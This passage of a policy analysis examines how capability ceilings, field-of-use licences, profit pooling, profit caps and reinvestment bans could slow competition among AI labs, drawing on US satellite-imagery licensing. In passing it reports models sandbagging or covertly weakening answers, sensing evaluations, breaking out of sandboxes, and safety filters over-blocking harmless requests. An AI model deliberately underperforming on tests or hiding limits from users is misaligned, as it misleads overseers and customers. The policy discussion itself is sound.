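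OpenAI set a similar limit on GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version would review and patch code but would not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows how to attack a flaw. OpenAI planned to relax some limits for trusted users of its Daybreak programme. In early November it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in the programme's higher tier, and said it would extend access to the whole tier over the following weeks.

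The latest versions at the start of December 2026 were:

| | For the public | For vetted customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, which blocks exploit writing and most biology research | Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter default cyber limits than GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorized security research |

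These caps have not stopped the labs from building models that are better at hacking. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. Yet the public version became more restricted, and OpenAI admits that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cybersecurity work it permits. The labs also compete for vetted customers, who pay too, so a cap on the public product removes only part of the incentive to race.

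Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also limited version 5.2's gains during training in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. Anthropic says the model is about as good at these skills as the company's earlier Opus 5.5, and that its general programming ability did not suffer.

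This is the 2026 cap most relevant to the race, because a model that is good at AI research can help a lab build the next model sooner. But a lab could limit this skill in its product and keep an unrestricted version for its own researchers. The cap would then withhold help mainly from the lab's competitors. Customers may not know about such a limit. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the model gave deliberately weakened help with building advanced AI without telling users, and that the company later changed this. A joint project should require contractors to disclose their caps and apply any cap on AI research to their internal models too, except in work for the project.

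### Competing below a ceiling

Suppose the members capped the capability of the models that any seller could offer, and kept the cap fixed for years. Once a contractor reached the cap, a more capable model would bring no extra sales, so the contractors would have to compete on price and reliability. If $30 billion of the $40 billion prize would otherwise go to the lab with the most capable model, and $10 billion to the lab with the cheapest and most reliable one, the cap would remove the $30 billion. Each of two labs would then spend $2.5 billion on the contest instead of $10 billion.

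AI labs already compete in these ways. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, then cut this to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says the new model is just as hard to misuse. But neither lab had reached a ceiling on general ability, so they kept competing on that too.

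Price competition could also speed up research. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A lab that can produce answers more cheaply can run more AI researchers on the same chips. The ceiling would therefore slow the development of new abilities less than the smaller prize suggests, unless it also limited what contractors did internally.

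A ceiling that rose every January would preserve more of the race, because a contractor without a better model ready on the day would lose customers. If the ceiling stayed far below what all of them could build, none would need to hurry. But they would then have finished models they weren't allowed to sell, and would press the members to raise the ceiling faster.

Outside labs that ignored the ceiling would make it useless even sooner. Suppose contractors could sell nothing better than the best model of September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match that model between January and April 2027, and customers could then download equally good models for free. Catching up might take somewhat longer if open-weight developers depend on distilling commercial models, because they would have no better ones to copy.

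In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any policy on automated AI research should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. If pacing becomes necessary, they would define the point at which such research poses severe risks. A company that passed that point would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is more like a cap on research than a cap on products, and companies could still sell what they had already built.

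### How would anyone set the ceiling?

A general-purpose model has no single ability to measure, so the members would need to choose what the ceiling limits.

| What the ceiling limits | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on many tests | One number for every seller | Blocks harmless skills along with dangerous ones |
| Skill in one dangerous field | Leaves other skills alone | The skills overlap, as with programming and hacking |
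| Computing used in training | Fairly easy to audit | Better methods get more ability from the same computing |
| Anything that outsiders don't yet sell | Contractors lose few customers | Outsiders decide how fast the ceiling rises |

Forethought's draft combines two of these. Anyone approved to train a model above the draft's computing threshold outside the project must also accept oversight to verify that they are not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The draft doesn't define "meaningfully", and doing so would be the hard part. For example, a model that writes half of a lab's research code may still depend on people to choose the experiments.

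Definitions are easier to write in narrower fields, but testers still need judgment to apply them. Anthropic asks whether a model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon and, at a higher level, whether it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It placed Mythos 5.1 between the two levels "with some uncertainty". A contractor that could earn billions by staying under a ceiling should not decide such uncertain cases itself.

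Outside testers can help, but they currently need the lab's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organization METR were among those that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Two months earlier, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had been left out of such tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. A joint project could make access for outside testers a condition of the contract.

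The testers would need to examine the product both as sold and with its safeguards off. Published scores may not describe either version. For example, OpenAI's cyber results for GPT-6 Astra came from a version for approved defenders, not the default one. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and OpenAI also saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model deliberately did worse on a test, it could be approved for sale even though its capabilities exceeded the cap.

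The ceiling would also need a safety margin, because a customer or contractor can improve a model after the test. If a model became truly dangerous at a score of 80% on some test, and fine-tuning could add 15 points, the product should score no more than 65% when it went on sale. Better tuning methods would require a larger margin. Tests would also go out of date quickly. Fist and colleagues say that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months, which would make them about five times as great after a year.

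### How the United States capped satellite images

US licences for commercial satellites have used both delays and caps. A private company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) encouraged companies to build systems better than any foreign competitor's, but let the government restrict which images they collected or shared, because an adversary might find the images useful.

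From about 2000, companies could not sell images finer than 50 cm of ground per pixel, according to the image seller Apollo Mapping. Licences for half-metre satellites also made companies wait 24 hours before giving images at that resolution to anyone except the US government. A day-old picture is still good enough for a mapmaker but of little use to an army attacking a moving convoy.

The cap did not stop companies from building better satellites. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, took black-and-white pictures at 41 cm. The US government received them at full resolution, and other customers got versions reduced to 50 cm. This was much like selling Mythos to vetted customers and Fable to everyone else. The government was the industry's most important customer, so a company could expect to be paid for a sharper camera even if nobody else could buy the full-resolution images.

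NOAA relaxed the cap in 2014, as foreign companies improved and an American one, DigitalGlobe, prepared to launch WorldView-3, a satellite with 31 cm resolution. NOAA combined the higher cap with a delayed release by letting DigitalGlobe sell images as fine as 25 cm, but only from six months after the new satellite began operating.

Since the late 1990s, US law has barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those readily available from foreign companies. NOAA kept the limit at 2 metres until 2020, when it found that foreign companies were selling images at 40 cm and changed the limit to match.

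In May 2020, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) applied a similar idea to the whole industry. *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* says the rules would remove most limits on how companies operated their satellites, including limits on resolution. The rules also barred the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence. Restrictions now depend on whether a customer could get substantially the same images elsewhere. NOAA (2024) counted 94 licences in three tiers.

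| Tier | Who else offers comparable images | Licences in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside the US licensing system, such as foreign companies | 73 |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody | 20 |

More than three quarters of the licences were therefore in the least restricted tier. A satellite in Tier 3 can face temporary extra limits, which normally last no more than three years. According to Viventine, an unofficial guide to the rules, such limits on Umbra, an American radar-imaging company, ended on 19 July 2023. The following month, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Umbra was offering images at 16 cm.

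In December 2021, NOAA licensed Albedo, an American company, to sell 10 cm satellite images, finer than any then on the market. A 10 cm image has 25 times as many pixels as a 50 cm image of the same area. Payload's *Albedo Granted NOAA License to Sell 10cm Satellite Imagery* quotes an Albedo co-founder who says the industry had pushed for looser limits to make the United States more competitive. Contractors on a joint AI project would probably make the same argument.

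### Foreign availability and AI

If a joint project copied the 2020 rules, a contractor could sell any ability that customers could already buy from outsiders. Banning such sales would send customers to those outsiders without keeping the ability from anyone. In practice, the rule would delay releases until outsiders caught up, or about four to seven months if open-weight models were the benchmark. Contractors would have less reason to race, because none could profit from being the first in the world to sell a new ability. But they would still want products ready for when an outsider caught up, and the timing would depend on the least cautious outsider.

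The rule would also give a contractor less reason to guard its secrets. If a foreign lab copied an ability that the contractor was not yet allowed to sell, the copy would count as foreign availability, and the contractor could start selling. The members could refuse to count copied models, but they would then have to prove the copying, which has been difficult in the disputes over distillation.

Satellites are much easier to compare with each other than general-purpose AI models are. Even so, NOAA looks at more than resolution when it decides whether two satellites produce substantially the same images. It also considers factors such as the number of imaging bands, how often a satellite can return to the same place and what time of day it takes pictures. A similar list for a general-purpose model would include hundreds of tasks, and a contractor would look for the ones that best supported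 its case.

The 24-hour wait has no close equivalent in AI, because it worked by letting information go out of date. A model that can find security flaws is still dangerous a day or a year after its first use, unless people have fixed those flaws in the meantime. An AI capability cap might also need revision several times a year, whereas NOAA could leave its cap in place for over a decade because a rival satellite takes years to build and launch.

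Foreign availability is also a weaker excuse when each additional user adds to the danger. If one company already sells pictures of an airfield, a second seller gives an enemy little new information. But a second company selling help with biological weapons might have weaker safeguards or lower prices, and so reach people the first did not. For such capabilities, the members would need a cap that stayed in place even after outsiders had passed it. They would find it easier to agree on one before any contractor had a finished product to sell.

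## Would limits on use, exclusivity or reinvestment slow the race?

A joint project could also limit what customers use a model for, which contractors may sell it, and what a contractor does with the profit.

Limits on use have a long history in patent law. A field-of-use restriction might let a company make an engine for trucks but not for boats. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric*. It concerned amplifiers usable in both cinemas and home radios. The patent owners had given Western Electric and a related company exclusive rights to the commercial market, which included cinemas, and had licensed about 50 manufacturers to sell amplifiers for home use. One of these manufacturers sold amplifiers to General Talking Pictures, which leased sound equipment to cinemas. Both companies knew that the licence did not allow this,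 and the court held that both had infringed the patents.

Such licences divide a market. The 50 manufacturers competed for home customers but could not enter the cinema business. If a joint project gave one contractor the exclusive right to sell to hospitals and another the exclusive right to sell to schools, neither could win the other's customers by building a better model sooner. They would have little reason to race until the licences came up for renewal, but hospitals and schools would each have only one supplier.

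A patent owner can enforce a restriction most easily when the product, or the place where people use it, reveals the breach. Justice Hugo Black pointed out in his dissent that the amplifiers were a standard type that suited many fields. Nobody could therefore have identified a cinema amplifier by looking at it, but cinemas are public places, and the buyer knew about the restriction. The court did not decide what would happen to someone who bought an amplifier through ordinary trade.

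A contractor that sells API access is better placed to enforce limits on use than the amplifier makers. It never hands over the model, so it can refuse further requests from a customer who breaks the rules, provided it notices the breach.

### Which field is a spreadsheet in?

A model that can do almost any office task would do much the same work for a hospital, a bank and an arms manufacturer, because all three need to answer emails, fill in spreadsheets and write software. A seller could check that a customer was a hospital more easily than that a request was medical. But if a medical licence covered everything a hospital does, a hospital group could use the model to run an accounting business.

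Such leaks would restart some of the race. Suppose two contractors have exclusive fields worth $20 billion each, but half of all customers could in practice buy from either. The contractors would then compete for $20 billion, and in the contest model each would spend $5 billion on getting ahead.

The members could list the permitted fields, such as medicine and education, or list the forbidden ones and allow everything else. A permitted list shrinks the prize much more. If the permitted fields made up 20% of a $40 billion market, two contractors would compete for $8 billion and spend $2 billion each. If a forbidden list removed only 5% of the market, they would still spend $9.5 billion each.

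A permitted list would also keep unforeseen uses off the market until the members had approved them. This fits Forethought's hope that a monopoly project could speed up uses of AI with less economic and military value while banning especially dangerous ones. But labs would be reluctant to sign because they would lose most of their customers. People in other fields would also have to wait for a useful tool. Forethought's draft treaty describes beneficial AGI as helping people reason, make decisions and cooperate. Labs could say that about almost any office product, so a workable list would have to be much narrower.

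Labs would accept a short list of forbidden uses more readily, but the seller would have to recognize forbidden requests. Filters that screen requests by subject also catch harmless ones. Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes a user whose basic question about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, triggered Fable 5's biology safeguards. A seller may also be unable to see a forbidden use, as Anthropic was when the Pentagon ran its models.

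### Using the model to build the next one

AI research is the use that matters most for racing, and it is a tiny part of the market. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's limit on help with frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*. A contractor could therefore bar customers from using its models for AI research and lose almost no revenue.

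The restricted work included building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training), linking many chips for training, and designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken the model's answers on these topics by changing its instructions, adjusting its internal activity or giving it a little extra training. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics feared the limit would hamper academic testing and research in the public interest. A joint project with a similar limit would have the same problem, because outside safety researchers do much of the same technical work as people building a frontier model.

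A seller could look for this use by filtering requests automatically and checking who its customers are. Many of the requests that even a good filter flagged would be innocent, because the forbidden work is so rare. Suppose three requests in every 10,000 are for frontier AI research, and the filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 13 requests, of which 10 would be innocent. The research firm SemiAnalysis complains in Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* that Anthropic's safeguards caught its work on running models efficiently on chips. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

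Checking how buyers use a model also means keeping records. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* says that Anthropic stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its new filters, and for up to two years if the filters flagged a violation. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model for this reason. A foreign government might be even less willing to leave its prompts with a contractor in another country.

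The filter would miss research that looked like ordinary programming. A request to fix a slow data pipeline may come from a retailer or from a lab training a rival model, and a lab could divide its work so that no single request revealed the purpose. The filter would also miss indirect help, such as when a lab uses the model to do its accounts and has more money left for researchers.

Labs' standard terms already forbid customers to use their models to compete with them. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's older business terms (2023) explicitly allowed customers to build models that mainly classify or organize data. Under those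 terms, a shop could train a small model to sort its emails, but not a rival chatbot.

These terms have not stopped the alleged distillation campaigns. Anthropic's system card, quoted by Willison (2026), justifies the technical limit partly as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The terms also target commercial rivals rather than dangerous abilities. A customer that built a powerful research model but sold nothing could argue that it was not competing. A joint project would need to define the forbidden use by what the customer's model could do.

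Most importantly, the terms do not bind the seller. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But another lab could use the model to overtake the leader, and the frontier would advance each time a new lab took the lead. His rule would still stop a leader from using its best model to extend its lead.

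A joint project could let its contractors use the model for AI research only when the research was part of the project. To enforce this rule, it could run the model on its own machines, log every request from the contractors' staff and require them to say which job it was for. It could not stop an engineer from later using the model's ideas in the contractor's own research. Contractors would resist this rule much more than a limit on whom they could sell the model to, because the model's help with their own research might be worth more to them than the right to sell it.

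### Giving every contractor the same licence

Under an exclusive licence, one contractor would sell each new model, and the others would race to be chosen next time. A non-exclusive licence would let them all sell the same model from the same day. In the earlier example, $12 billion was at stake in the contest between products built on a shared model. Two contractors would spend $3 billion each on that contest, but $10 billion each competing for an exclusive licence worth $40 billion.

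The members could reduce the remaining contest with a grantback, a term that requires a licensee to share its improvements. If a contractor could keep an improvement to itself for two months instead of a year, the $12 billion prize might fall to about $2 billion, and each contractor would spend $0.5 billion competing for it. But a contractor that had to give its work to a competitor so soon might not improve the model at all. It could also keep its best ideas in the software around the model, or claim to have had them before the project began.

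The project could easily check release dates and licence terms, since it would issue the licences. Labs might sign if the project paid them enough for their research, because competition between similar products would leave little profit in sales.

### Sharing the profit whoever leads

Profit pooling would let the contractors keep selling but make winning less valuable. The labs would pay a share s of their profits from the project's models into a pool and divide it equally, regardless of which was ahead. Suppose there are two labs, and without pooling the leader would earn V and its rival nothing. With pooling, each would receive sV/2, and the leader would keep another (1 − s)V. Only that last part depends on who wins, so each lab would spend (1 − s)V/4 on speed.

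With V = $40 billion and s = 75%, the pool pays each lab $15 billion and leaves $10 billion to compete for. Each lab's spending on speed falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion.

| Share pooled | Each lab gets from the pool | Contested prize | Each spends on speed | Each lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $40bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| 50% | $10bn | $20bn | $5bn | $15bn |
| 75% | $15bn | $10bn | $2.5bn | $17.5bn |
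| 100% | $20bn | $0 | $0 | $20bn |

Two equal labs should therefore want to sign, since they would save money on a contest that each has at best an even chance of winning. A clear leader might refuse. If each dollar it spent did as much as four of its rival's, it would expect a profit of $25.6 billion without a pool and $21.4 billion with 75% pooled and split equally. The members could persuade it to join by giving it at least 64% of the pool instead of half. They would have to fix that share in advance, because otherwise the labs would race to qualify for a larger one.

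The contract would also need to define profit carefully. If labs could deduct their spending on speed before paying into the pool, and also shared losses through it, each would spend $4 billion instead of $2.5 billion, because its rival would bear part of the cost. A lab could also shift profit out of the pool by paying inflated prices to an affiliate that isn't part of it.

Pooling profits weakens the incentive to do good work. If two labs pool 75% of their profits and split the pool equally, a lab that wins $100 of profit from its rival keeps only $25. If it earns the $100 by finding new customers or cutting costs, it keeps $62.50, because it gets back half of the $75 it pays in. With ten labs, it would keep only $32.50 of that new profit. The members could offset this by paying contractors for results they wanted, such as better safety tests, though that would add to the project's cost.

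Bostrom expects shared ownership to have a similar effect between countries. If rival states and their wealthy citizens owned shares in a leading AGI company, they would profit from its success and so might be less willing to join a risky race. He doubts this would be enough today to make America's rivals give up their own programmes. Contractors could also hold shares in one another, but each would still have reasons besides profit to want to be first.

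### When sharing looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to share profits may break competition law. In 1940 the two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, agreed to set prices jointly and pool their profits, while keeping separate newsrooms. The Supreme Court ruled against the arrangement in 1969. Congress exempted some newspaper agreements of this kind the next year, but AI labs would need their own exemption.

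Dividing up fields is risky too. If two labs agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, as in Felstead's example, US courts would normally treat the deal as illegal without weighing its benefits. In 1945 the Supreme Court condemned a glass-industry cartel whose members held licences limited to different parts of the market. A project that owned a model and licensed it by field would have a better defence than contractors that divided the market among themselves. US regulators' licensing guidelines, summarized in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ/FTC Issue Final Revised Antitrust-Intellectual Property Licensing Guidelines*, treat field restrictions, exclusive rights and grantbacks as common licence terms to analyse.

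A US law protects some joint research from being automatically ruled illegal, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict marketing or allocate markets. Regulators also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. New guidelines would help, though private companies could still sue. Felstead argues that labs would not break antitrust law by pausing development if a law required them to. By the same reasoning, the members could write the pool into legislation instead of leaving the contractors to agree on it. They would need legislation in several legal systems, because a US exemption would not bind the European Union or Japan.

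### Caps on profit

A profit cap lowers the prize only if the cap is below what the winner would otherwise earn. If the members capped each lab's profit at $15 billion, the $40 billion prize would shrink to $15 billion, and each of two labs would spend $3.75 billion on speed. But if the lab could deduct that spending before applying the cap, the winner would be spending profit above the cap, which it could not keep anyway. In the contest model, two equal labs could then spend $15 billion each, more than with no cap. A lab could also spend excess profit on high salaries or on payments to companies its owners controlled.

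OpenAI tried a much looser cap in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A cap that high would not have reduced a $40 billion prize for an investor who put in $1 billion. It would be hard to persuade the labs' current owners to accept a much lower one, given the profits they expect.

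Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI firms would promise to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. That is now around $1.2 trillion a year, 30 times the $40 billion prize, so the clause would not affect the contest in these examples. It is mainly meant to spread the benefits if one company becomes extraordinarily rich. Labs expect to pay nothing for years, so they might be willing to sign, but the clause would do little to slow them now.

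### What the money may buy

A reinvestment ban would let contractors keep their profits but forbid them to spend sales income on frontier training outside the project. A lab with other funding could easily comply without changing its spending. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion selling the project's models, raises another $10 billion from investors, and plans to spend half the total on customer service and half on training its own model. It could pay for customer service with the sales income and for training with the investors' money.

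A reinvestment ban would have more effect on a lab that could not raise money elsewhere. But the money from Anthropic's stock market listing would cover its costs for more than a year at its recent rate of spending. Even without new investors, a lab could get around the ban by paying its profits out to shareholders and inviting them to buy new shares. The members would do better to limit outside training directly, and if they banned it completely, a reinvestment ban would add little.

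Labs might sign a loose reinvestment ban because they could easily get around it. A strict ban would limit their total spending on private frontier research, which would take away much of their independence.

A separate sales company would go further by taking the profits away from the people who decide how fast to work. The contractor would develop models for a fee, and another company would sell them. The European Union similarly separated energy networks from energy suppliers in 2009, with separate ownership as one option. Separate ownership would be essential here, because shareholders who owned both AI companies could still press the contractor to hurry, and the contractor's staff would still gain if they held shares in the seller.

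Existing shareholders could receive shares in both companies at the split and then have to sell their shares in one of them within a fixed time. That would make the plan easier to accept, although a lab's executives would still lose control of the business they had built. The new seller could recreate the old incentive by paying the contractor a bonus for early delivery or promising its managers well-paid jobs, so the contract would need to bar both. The members would also have to give up some of the customer feedback that helps developers find faults.

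### Inspecting companies in several countries

No single inspector could check all these limits, because the evidence is in different places.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to see | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted fields and AI research | Customers' identities and records of their requests | The project, if it runs the model; otherwise inspectors at each contractor |
| Non-exclusive licences and grantbacks | Licence terms, release dates and improvements | The project's lawyers and engineers |
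| Profit pools and caps | Accounts of every affiliate | Joint auditors, with help from each country's tax authority |
| Reinvestment ban | Research budgets and use of chips | Joint auditors and data-centre inspectors |
| Separate sales company | Share registers, staff contracts and payments between the companies | Financial and competition regulators in each country |

Tax authorities already have some of the information on profits. Under an international system, corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million report their revenue, profit and tax for each country where they operate. But governments may use these reports only for limited purposes, so the members would need a new agreement before the project's auditors could use them. The reports also give only totals for each country, so they would not show which sales involved a project-derived model.

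The project could avoid much of this work by running the models itself and collecting customers' payments. It would then know each contractor's sales and could pay out the pooled share directly. It would still have to audit costs, and labs would dislike showing the project their whole customer list.

A proven breach might also go unpunished. In Forethought's draft, enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block a penalty against an American contractor even if every other member wanted one. The draft would work better if penalties for breaking a commercial limit took effect automatically and waiving them required a two-thirds vote of the members. The United States would then need other members' support to protect a contractor that cheated, unless it held two thirds of the votes itself.
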